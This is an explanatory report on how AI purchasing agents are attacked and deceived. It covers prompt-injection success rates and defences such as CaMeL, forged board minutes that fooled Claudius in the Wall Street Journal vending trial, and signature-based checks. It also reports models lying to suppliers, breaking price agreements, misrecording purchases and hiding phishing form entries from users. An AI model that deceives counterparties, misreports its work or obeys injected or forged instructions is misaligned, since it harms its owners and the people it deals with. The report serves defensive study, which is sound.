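The researchers used GPT-5 to judge all the outcomes, including those of agents that ran on GPT-5. Its verdicts on attack success matched those of human reviewers about 91 percent of the time. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini in the agents raised the attack success rate by 27 points in NanoBrowser but only one point in BrowserUse, so a buyer can't infer an agent's safety from its model alone.

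Attacks worked best when they promoted something similar to what the user wanted. The agents bought the promoted product in 71 to 79 percent of runs when it was in the same category, but in only 28 to 31 percent when it was from a different one. This helps competing sellers, whose products are by definition similar. Attacks that harmed the user succeeded about half the time, but fewer than one in five of those runs disrupted the task, so the user usually received what looked like an ordinary result and might not notice the attack.

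More capable agents may be more exposed in one respect, because an agent that gets lost on the site never reaches the planted review. When Wang and colleagues took the BrowserUse agent directly to the text, the success rate for one type of attack rose from 71 to 97 percent.

In one experiment, the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 fell from 56 to 19 percent when the star rating contradicted the malicious review, apparently because the model detected the conflict. The rate for Gemini stayed at 86 percent. Checking for such conflicts is a possible defence, but the attacker also sets the rating and can make it match the review.

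Both models date from 2025, and the researchers did not test added defences. They also used a fixed set of attacks, but a determined attacker would adjust the wording after each failure.

### Success rates in 2026 system cards

Developers report results for newer models in system cards, the safety documents they publish with a release. Anthropic's cards give attack success rates for different numbers of attempts, which matters because a sender can keep rewriting an email until one version works.

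| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, general test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, the same Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

The figures for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, come from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios.

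If every attempt on Opus 4.6's screen test had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, an attacker making 12 attempts would have succeeded at least once 90 percent of the time. The success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6 percent, so some scenarios must have been far harder to break than others. A single-attempt rate therefore doesn't predict how well an agent will resist an attacker who keeps trying.

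The results for Opus 5 are a large improvement, but even a 2 percent failure rate can be worth an attacker's effort. If an attacker sent 15 versions of an invoice to each of 1,000 companies, and their agents failed at the rate in the Gray Swan test, agents at about 20 of them would follow the instruction. The attacker would have to send 15,000 emails, far fewer than the million in the campaign that Microsoft described.

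The zero result in the browser test applies to Anthropic's own software, according to The Decoder. A company that builds an ordering agent on the same model may not have the same safeguards. Trent recommends testing the agent by sending harmless instructions to a spare mailbox and checking whether it forwards or pays anything.

These rates are also much lower than StakeBench's, but not all of the difference reflects progress, because the tests used different agents and goals, and StakeBench included attacks that closely resembled the user's own request. Results in the simulated Magentic Marketplace also varied widely between models.

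### Removing invisible text

The simplest defence is to remove text that a person couldn't see from a document before the model reads it. Software can delete characters that screens don't display, and text that is too small, transparent or off the page. A stricter method takes a picture of the page and uses character recognition to read only what appears in it. Microsoft uses such pictures in its mail filter and advises companies to remove invisible characters before an AI assistant reads an email.

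Removing the characters has few drawbacks. Microsoft's first search for them wrongly detected messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters, but an exception for those flags solved the problem. Microsoft did not measure how much removal reduces attacks on agents, but it should stop the hidden instruction in October's fake invoices from reaching an agent's model intact.

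Character recognition would not stop a visible instruction. Reviews like those in StakeBench appear on the page as ordinary text, and *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports an attack that needed only an invented conversation. When Wang and colleagues added false promotional claims to the photo of a 15-pack of Diet Pepsi, the agent chose that pack 77 percent of the time, up from 10 percent. Adding a low star rating reduced this to 23 percent. Character recognition would also have passed the false claims in the photo on to the model, because they were visible.

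### Training models to ignore embedded instructions

Developers can train a model on examples in which a document contains a planted instruction. In one example, the user asks for a summary of an invoice that contains an instruction to forward it. The training rewards the model for writing the summary and penalises it for forwarding anything. After many such examples, the model becomes less likely to obey instructions in documents, including instructions it has not seen before.

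This defence adds no step to the agent's work and covers visible as well as hidden text. It probably accounts for part of the fall from 5.5 to 2.0 percent between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, though the two models differ in other ways. However, the defence may make a model too suspicious. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to rank its instructions by source and found that it also refused some harmless requests. An ordering agent with this fault might ignore a supplier's genuine request to quote an order number.

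Training a model to resist injected instructions only lowers the odds that an attack will succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including several based on training. Most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

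Developers can add a second model that looks for injections and blocks suspicious text. With safeguards of this general kind, an attacker's chance of success within 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 fell from 78.6 to 57.1 percent. Sublime Security sells protection against these attacks, but its *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* acknowledges that no complete technical solution exists.

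### Separating reading from paying

A company can instead assume that some hidden instruction will fool the model, and make sure that a fooled model can't send money. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It would handle the cup invoice like this:

1. The owner asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice if it matches the order.
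2. A planning model, which sees only that request, writes a short program. The program finds the invoice, extracts the amount, compares it with the order and pays the account on file.
3. A reading model opens the invoice and returns the amount. It has no tools, so it cannot send an email or make a payment.
4. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source. It records, for example, that the amount came from the supplier's email and the account number from the chain's own records.
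5. Before each action, the software checks the labels against rules that the owner has set. One rule might forbid payment to any account number that came from an email.

Text in the invoice can still cause the reading model to return $900 instead of $600. The program would then stop because $900 does not match the order. The text can't add a step, such as forwarding the invoice, because the planning model finished writing the program before the email was opened.

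With its security guarantees in force, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test set covering email, banking, travel booking and workplace messaging. An undefended agent completed 84 percent. CaMeL also had to process almost three times as much text, which raises the running cost by a similar factor, but a few extra cents of computing would hardly matter on a $600 invoice.

The owner's time may cost more, because someone has to write the rules and update them when suppliers or procedures change. Rules that are too loose let bad payments through, while overly strict ones make the agent ask for permission so often that people may start approving requests without checking them.

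CaMeL suits invoices because the steps are known in advance. An agent that shops on unfamiliar websites has to look at each page before deciding where to click, so a complete plan is hard to write. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planning model writes a branching plan before it sees any page, with steps such as "if a discount box appears, enter the code". These agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of the best unprotected ones. An attacker could also use what the researchers call branch steering, which means changing what a page displays so that the agent takes the wrong branch of a valid plan without receiving any new instruction.

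Fides, a 2025 system from Microsoft researchers, uses the same labelling idea. It lets the planning model keep working as results come in, but hides untrusted content from it and blocks risky actions that depend on that content.

A small company can get much of the benefit without any of these systems. One model copies the supplier's name, invoice number and amount into fixed fields. A conventional program does the matching and pays only accounts that a person has approved. The model has no access to the payment tool, so hidden text can at most make it enter a wrong value in a field, which the program then checks.

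### Lies that contain no instruction

Suppose the supplier delivers 10 cartons but bills for the 12 that the café chain ordered. The invoice contains no invisible text to remove and no embedded instructions to ignore, so a model trained to ignore such instructions will still copy the figure. CaMeL will correctly label the 12 as coming from the supplier, find that it matches the order, and pay $600 to the right account. The chain loses $100 although every defence has worked as designed. Verifying the sender wouldn't help either, as with a false stock report. To detect the overcharge, the agent needs a count of the delivered cartons from someone other than the supplier.

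Zscaler's second case shows how much an independent reference can help. A fake copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained hidden text claiming that it was the official site. Zscaler asked 26 models which sites they could trust. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the fake when it saw the page alone, and GPT-5.4 accepted it when it saw the page alongside other web sources but not the real site. None of the models accepted the fake when they could compare it with the real site.

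## Forged documents and false claims in negotiation

A supplier can mislead a purchasing agent without a hidden instruction by lying about who has approved a deal, which rules apply or what has happened. For example, it might tell the café chain's agent that the owner has already agreed to $60 a carton, that a new packaging law requires a surcharge, or that no cups will be left by tomorrow because of a factory fire.

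Such claims are sometimes true, so the agent can't reject them all, but it often has only the message to judge them by. The most complete record of how language models handle this comes from a few small shops run by models, where many of the customers were trying to trick them.

### Project Vend in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It decided what to stock, searched the web for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, so the trial mainly tested how Claudius handled customers.

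The customers won concessions just by asking. Anthropic reports that staff persuaded Claudius to hand out discount codes, and then to apply them to prices it had already quoted. It gave away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. An employee asked why it offered a 25 percent staff discount when 99 percent of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed with the criticism and announced the end of discount codes, but offered them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests.

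For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave it better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. It also had to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) lists among the most effective changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

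Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half. But Seymour approved roughly 89 percent of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Seymour's management.

Claudius still believed claims it could have checked. While staff were choosing a name for the manager, one employee said their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir, a member of staff, was now the actual chief executive of the business. The people running the project had to give the job back to Seymour.

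Another employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price. Both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The law is real, so they were right to drop the deal. A journalist at the Wall Street Journal also tried citing a rule, but he had made it up.

### The Wall Street Journal's vending machine

In mid-November 2025 Anthropic let the Journal's newsroom try Claudius for three weeks. Joanna Stern, who stocked the vending machine, described the trial in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried. Claudius started with $1,000. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that a person approved its orders at first, and that it could later place orders of up to $80 on its own.

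The first version ran on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was strict while only a handful of people could write to it, and told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. The reporter Katherine Long spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it eventually announced two hours of free goods. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, invented a Journal rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He told Claudius that it was breaking the rule and had to stop charging, and Claudius cut every price to zero.

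Around the same time, other journalists convinced Claudius to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", as well as wine and a live fish. Claudius gave them all away and was soon more than $1,000 in the red. The Journal's headline, listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313*, put the loss at "hundreds of dollars", perhaps because the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

The $80 limit gave little protection. A PlayStation costs several times that, so a person presumably let the order through. The limit also applied only to purchases, so it did not stop Claudius from losing money by giving away stock it had already bought.

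After a week Anthropic switched to a second version, which ran on Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash as manager. Seymour ended the giveaway, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special orders. Long then showed Claudius a PDF describing the business as a Delaware public-benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for Journal employees. She added minutes of an invented board meeting that named people in the chat as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and temporarily stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour. Seymour resisted at first but gave in after talking it over with Claudius, and everything became free again.

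### Why the supervising agent gave way

Long's forgery worked partly because it targeted the approval process. Seymour could have refused another request for free snacks, but according to the forged minutes, it no longer had the right to refuse. Seymour also learned of the minutes from Claudius, which had already been fooled, and discussed them with Claudius before accepting them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found in its own offices that the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots. A second agent adds little protection if it has the same weaknesses and information as the first.

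Another possible cause, Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested, is that Claudius lost track of its goals and rules as weeks of conversation filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team behind the trial, also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic offers to its users.

Comparing the consequences of the two possible mistakes should have made the agents cautious. If the minutes were genuine, waiting a day to ask a person would have meant a few improper sales, whereas the shop lost its stock because the agents acted on forged ones. An agent that accepted board papers only with a valid digital signature would have rejected the forged minutes, however official they looked.

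The trial probably overstates how often ordinary counterparties would try this. The journalists were playing a game at Anthropic's invitation and risked nothing by lying. A supplier that forged a customer's board minutes would risk prosecution and the loss of the customer, though it could also gain far more than the free snacks at stake in the trial.

Later versions seem to have done better. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, says of the office machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." But Petersson has an interest in saying so, and Anthropic had noticed by December that its staff were tiring of trying to trick Claudius, so the shop may look more robust because fewer people are attacking it.

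About 25 Fortune journalists then tried to make a newer Andon Labs agent, Vendo, misbehave while it was buying supplies for a conference. It refused to buy firearms and marijuana. An editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat the request as official, and Vendo rejected that too. This is encouraging, but Vendo may have objected to the goods rather than the letter, so it doesn't show that the agent would reject a forged request for something harmless, as Long's was. Vendo also lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference.

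### Cheating suppliers in a simulated year

Claudius's main opponents were customers, but in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation of the same kind of business, suppliers can cheat too. A model starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can from one vending machine, which costs $2 a day to keep in place. It searches for suppliers and orders by email. Some quote unreasonable prices, and some offer one deal and then try to switch to a worse one. Deliveries arrive late, and a supplier that has been reliable for months can go out of business, so an agent that pays in advance may lose its money.

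The table gives average final balances over five or six runs, from Andon Labs' leaderboard and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Approximate final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
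| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times what the best model makes. The scores also measure pricing, restocking and bargaining, so a model can rank high without being especially hard to fool. Andon Labs says, though, that the leading models all find good prices by negotiating persistently or looking for better suppliers.

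Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, which followed Opus 4.7 in May 2026, sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid more than $9,000 for an overpriced "membership", close to what Opus 4.7 makes in a year. Opus 4.7 also negotiated prices about half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted.

Yet the same model resisted most of the prompt injections in the Gray Swan test. A model that ignores instructions in a supplier's email can therefore still treat the claims in the supplier's sales pitch as true.

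Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs reduced how much it reasoned before each step. Andon Labs attributes this to long reasoning filling the context window, which forces the software to replace older text with a summary. At the highest reasoning setting, this happened more than twice as often as with Opus 4.7, so the agent may have lost what it had learned about its suppliers. This hypothesis fits the explanation that Anthropic and Andon Labs gave for Claudius's collapse at the Journal.

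### Purchasing agents that lie to suppliers

Stronger models in the simulation often used deception themselves. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 a can for soda. It asked for $1.00, and the supplier refused. It then falsely told a second supplier that the first was charging $1.00, and the second matched that price, which was 26 percent less than the model had been paying.

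In another run, the same model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its price history. It also described three weeks of dealings as "months". Language models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

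Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol invented quotes too. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods it had never paid for. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a similar lie about a rival distributor's lower price. But GPT-6 Astra earned the highest score without lying.

A supplier that uses software to answer emails therefore faces the same problem as a buyer. If the software matches any price a customer claims to have been offered elsewhere, it will match invented prices too. Asking for a copy of the competing quote would help only a little, because an agent that can invent a price can also forge the quote.

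### Bad advice and broken promises in the Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other, but each tries to make the most money for itself. According to Claude World, a site that summarised the runs, Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and kept its own good suppliers secret. When GPT-5.2 was short of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22 to 75 percent.

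Giving a rival this kind of bad advice is profitable because the Arena's customers nearly always choose the machine with the lowest price. If Opus 4.6 buys a can for $1.00 and its rival follows the advice and pays $1.35, Opus 4.6 can sell at $1.30 for a profit, while the rival would lose money at that price. The rival could protect itself by emailing a few other suppliers for quotes.

Agents also lied about what they would do next. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a July 2026 game in which GPT-5.6 Sol and its competitors were all buying drinks for $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

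If three vending machine operators agree to charge $2.15 a bottle and share 300 customers equally, each makes a profit of 65 cents on 100 bottles, or $65. An operator that undercuts the others by a cent and takes every customer makes 64 cents on 300 bottles, or $192. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements across its runs, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Real companies that made these agreements would be fixing prices illegally, so a court would be unlikely to enforce them.

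Some of the models knew that they were in a simulation, which makes their lies weaker evidence of what they would do with real suppliers. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a refund because the customers were not real. Suspecting a simulation can also distort how models respond to being lied to. Claude Fable 5.2 suspected that its trading partners were fake and thought a supplier's closure was a set-up, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Its suspicions were partly correct, since some suppliers in the test do cheat, but it placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, bargained weakly and finished 12th.

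### Absurd claims about the price of coffee beans

A negotiator can also make claims so strange that nobody would think to prepare a model for them. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this at Microsoft with a simple market. A seller has ten coffee beans and values each at $4, while a buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 leaves both better off, but the buyer gains much more if it can push the price below $4.

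| Price per bean | Beans the buyer can afford | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 5 | $10 | $10 |
| $5 | 6 | $18 | $6 |
| $3 | 10 | $50 | −$10 |
| $2 | 10 | $60 | −$20 |

The researchers first had GPT-5 play both sides for 1,000 rounds without any special tactics, and every deal fell between $4 and $8. They then gave a language model 2,500 Wikipedia articles on subjects from game theory to ancient trade routes, and had it turn each into about a dozen negotiating tactics, around 30,000 in all. One tactic, drawn from an article on neural networks, was to claim that the buyer's payment software was mathematically unable to pay more than $3 a bean. Other buyers cited an invented treaty that capped the price of coffee, or a climate emergency that would soon make the beans worthless.

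A GPT-5 buyer used these tactics on three sellers, with five turns to reach a deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2 percent of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5 percent and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1 percent. GPT-5's rate is low but unlikely to be due to chance. If GPT-5 also sold at a loss 0.5 percent of the time without the tactics, the chance of it having no losses in the first 1,000 rounds would be less than 1 percent.

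These rates probably understate the danger. They leave out bad deals that stay above $4, so a seller talked down from $6 to $4.10 counts as unharmed. They are also averages over thousands of tactics, most of which may be useless, but a buyer that found an effective one could keep using it.

Huang and colleagues think absurd claims work because developers train models to resist the tricks that fool people. The models handled familiar tactics well, such as an extreme opening offer or an appeal to authority. But a model has no practised response to an imaginary treaty and tends to engage with the story. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training a model on absurd claims to see whether the losses stopped.

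The losing side in this experiment was always a seller. The researchers did not report how often a supplier's absurd story would make a purchasing agent pay more than $8. A buyer has less information, though, if only the supplier knows its costs. Their experiments used GPT-5.1, and they say later work found a similar pattern with GPT-5.4.

### Owners who don't notice a worse bargain

Even when nobody lies, a buyer with a weaker agent may pay more and may not realise it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in December 2025 with 69 employees, who each got $100 to spend on their colleagues' belongings. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then did all the bargaining without consulting them again. In the market whose results counted, the agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

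Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, differences of 12 to 13 percent of the average price of about $20. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

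The owners saw almost no difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If each had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would have occurred about one time in three. They could also see all four sets of results when ranking them, while an ordinary owner sees only the deal the agent made.

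Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to what buyers paid. Sellers who gave such instructions got higher prices, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. The participants were volunteers trading second-hand goods with colleagues, and Anthropic did not design the market to be adversarial. People buying a standard product with a published price would find it easier to spot a bad deal.

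### How far newer models have improved

The common objection that stories like Claudius's involve old models, and that newer ones resist most of these tricks, is partly right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted an invented rule in a chat message, Vendo rejected a forged letter, and the two larger models in the coffee-bean test lost money far less often than the small one. A single crude lie probably poses little risk to a company that buys through a leading model today.

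But the improvement has not been steady. Opus 4.8 was newer than Opus 4.7 and far easier to swindle, and the difference between its two reasoning settings shows that changing the configuration can matter as much as changing the model. An owner who updates an agent automatically could therefore unknowingly make it easier to fool. The models on the other side of the negotiation have improved as well, and some now invent price histories that a supplier finds convincing.

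As with prompt injection, a low failure rate is less reassuring when a counterparty can keep trying. Long needed more than 140 messages for her first success, and she returned with forged documents after Anthropic had installed a better model. Trials with late-2026 models have mostly used simulated suppliers, which do not spend a week studying one agent's weaknesses. A harder test would be to repeat the Journal's trial with a current model and let the journalists keep what they win.

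## Checking who sent the data

Many of these deceptions work because the agent doesn't know who it is dealing with. In a fake online shop, for example, a criminal copies a brand's website, takes payment and sends nothing. An agent that could tell who ran the site would not place the order.

### Fake shops and the agents that find them

Copying an online shop now takes a few hours. By 15 November 2026, the data company Spokeo had found 65 fake shops imitating 60 brands, including Converse and L.L. Bean, according to Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026). The security company Netcraft identified 100,000 AI-generated sites imitating almost 200 brands in 2025 (McCarty Carino, 2026). TechSpot describes clones of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm that appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results, took orders and card details, and delivered nothing.

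In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy the brand online and whether it had regional websites. About 9 percent of the 6,795 answers it collected in two rounds included a risky site, as Antipov reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (2026). The rate was 15 percent for Perplexity, 8 percent for ChatGPT and 4 percent for Gemini.

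Landymore's *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (2026) reports that 57 percent of the answers with a risky site recommended shopping there, 34 percent gave the link without comment and 9 percent warned against it. The chatbots therefore recommended a risky site in about 5 percent of all answers. Podqi's count of risky sites included fake shops, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses, which a criminal could later take over.

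Questions about regional sites and international delivery produced risky sites most often, in 16 percent of answers. Perplexity listed us-stussy.com as the official site of the clothing brand Stüssy and the best place for guaranteed authentic items, although the real address is stussy.com. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones, so the risk is greater for a business whose agent looks for small suppliers.

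Podqi sells protection against such sites, and its figures come from prepared questions, so they don't show how many shoppers lost money. The rate fell from 12 percent in the first round to 7 percent in the second. Focal News gives a higher figure from Podqi, more than 18 percent, possibly because it uses a broader definition that covers answers drawing on any "fake, infringing or invalid" site. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* counted only links to sites that attackers controlled and found them in 1.7 percent of 2,905 answers, but most of its questions were about how to log in to an account, not where to shop.

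Agents can do worse when they choose for themselves. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that nine models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times and bought an obviously fake deal 37 percent of the time. Only Claude Opus never did. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes a study in which researchers placed an invented company among five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended the invented company in 94 to 100 percent of runs. Claude Fable 5, the newest, consistently left it out because it could not verify the company.

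In *Can AI Shopping Agents Be Trusted?*, Kankaala, who works for the security company F-Secure, tested what an agent might give away to an unknown site. She built a shopping agent and a mock marketplace. She gave the agent loose instructions and ran it on Claude Haiku, a cheaper model, because she expects many companies to economise in the same way. The agent's memory held the user's address, card details, date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security number. One product review mentioned a 30 percent discount code and linked to an outside page with a form for entering personal details.

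In 12 of 100 runs, the agent opened a phishing page and filled in the form, and it almost never told the user afterwards. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 20 percent. Although the page wasn't a shop, the agent made the same mistake as a shopper who trusts a cloned site. If ordinary software had restricted the agent to the marketplace's own web address, all 12 attempts would have failed.

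A fake shop can have a secure web connection. The connection relies on a certificate showing that the site controls its address, and a criminal who registers converseshop.us.com can get a valid one. To learn that Converse uses converse.com, the agent needs another source, such as a list of approved sellers that its owner keeps.

### How a digital signature works

Most stronger checks use digital signatures. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. The example below uses a common method called RSA, with numbers small enough to check on a calculator. The cup supplier wants to sign an invoice for $600. Its public key is the pair 3 and 33, and its private key is 7.

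1. The supplier's software reduces the invoice to a short number called a hash. Here the hash is the remainder after dividing the amount by 33, so 600 gives 6.
2. It raises the hash to the power of the private key, 6⁷ = 279,936, and again takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 30. This is the signature, and the supplier sends it with the invoice.
3. The café's software raises the signature to the power of 3, from the public key. 30³ = 27,000, which leaves a remainder of 6.
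4. It then calculates the hash of the invoice it received. This is also 6, so the signature is valid.

If a thief changes the amount to $900 on the way, the hash becomes 9 while the signature still gives 6, and the software rejects the invoice. The thief would need the private key to make a new signature that matches. Anyone could work out a private key as small as 7, but real RSA keys usually have more than 600 digits. Real hashes also cover every character in the file, whereas the hash in this example would miss a change from $600 to $633.

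A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but the file's contents may still be false. A supplier can validly sign an invoice for cartons it never delivered.

Checking a signature does not show who owns the key that made it. A stranger can create a pair of keys, attach the supplier's name to them and sign a forged invoice. The café therefore has to get the supplier's public key from a source it trusts, such as its own records or an organisation that has checked the supplier's identity. A signature also stays valid after the invoice is paid, so the software must keep a list of paid invoice numbers to avoid paying a genuine invoice twice.

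### Signed email and e-invoicing networks

Many mail servers sign email automatically. Under a standard called DKIM, the sender's server signs each message with a key belonging to its domain, the part of the address after the @. The receiving server checks the signature using the public key in the domain's published records. Under a related standard, DMARC, the receiving server also checks that the authenticated domain matches the one the reader sees. DMARC also lets the domain's owner ask other servers to reject messages that fail. Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use both standards since February 2024, but a small supplier may not have set them up.

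An impostor can get around these checks by registering a domain that differs from the supplier's by one letter. The impostor's mail will carry a valid signature because the impostor owns that domain. Purchasing software can catch this by comparing the domain with the one in its supplier records, and it does this more reliably than a hurried clerk.

People can also sign email with a personal key, using a standard called S/MIME. If the key is on a separate device, someone who steals only the mailbox password can't sign messages. But each sender has to obtain and maintain a certificate, which is a lot of work for a small cup supplier.

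An e-invoicing network replaces email for sending invoices. In Peppol, which began as a European project for government purchasing, a supplier gives its invoice to a certified service provider. That provider signs the message and sends it to the buyer's provider, which checks the signature and delivers the invoice. The network relies on each provider to know who its customers are. Governments have driven much of the adoption. Belgium, for example, has required most of its businesses to send one another structured electronic invoices since January 2026, with Peppol as the standard route.

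The invoice arrives as fixed fields, such as the amount and account number, so ordinary software can process it without a language model. The café gets the full benefit only if it stops paying invoices that arrive by email, because otherwise a stranger with a forged invoice will send it that way.

### Company registers, product data and photos

Before adding a new supplier, an agent can look up the supplier's company number or tax number in a public register. It can also look for a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that banks and regulators use. Well over two million companies and other organisations have one. These registers would expose a completely invented company, but they can't show that the person sending an email works for the company named in it, because an impostor can copy a real company's number from its website.

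A register's reliability also depends on its own checks. Britain's company register did not require new directors to prove their identity until November 2025. A newer, signed form of the Legal Entity Identifier can state a person's role in a company. The forged board papers in the Wall Street Journal's office lacked this kind of proof.

For goods, an agent can check the barcode number. GS1, the organisation that issues these numbers, runs a service showing which company holds each one, so a mismatch between that company and the brand is a warning sign. A manufacturer could also digitally sign its product specifications. An agent could then detect that a reseller had changed a battery's life from 20 hours to 40, but not that the manufacturer had exaggerated the original figure. For most products, no rule requires sellers to supply signed specifications.

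Photos can carry Content Credentials, a signed record of which camera or program made an image and any later edits. Leica introduced a camera with them in 2023, and Google added them to its Pixel 10 phones in 2025. Most product photos still have none, so an agent that rejected every unsigned photo would exclude most products. A genuine photo can also show a different item from the one the seller ships.

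### Confirming bank details by another route

When a supplier sends new bank details, the café can phone the supplier on a number it already has on file. Banks offer a weaker check, comparing the name the payer enters with the name on the account. Large British banks introduced it in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer it since October 2025. The name check catches an account in a stranger's name, but a criminal may open one in a company name that looks similar to the supplier's.

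The phone call costs little compared with the possible loss. If it takes $10 of staff time, and a false account would receive one $600 payment before anyone noticed, calling pays for itself when at least one request in 60 is fraudulent. If the fraud would go on for a year and divert $7,200, calling pays for itself when at least one request in 720 is fraudulent.

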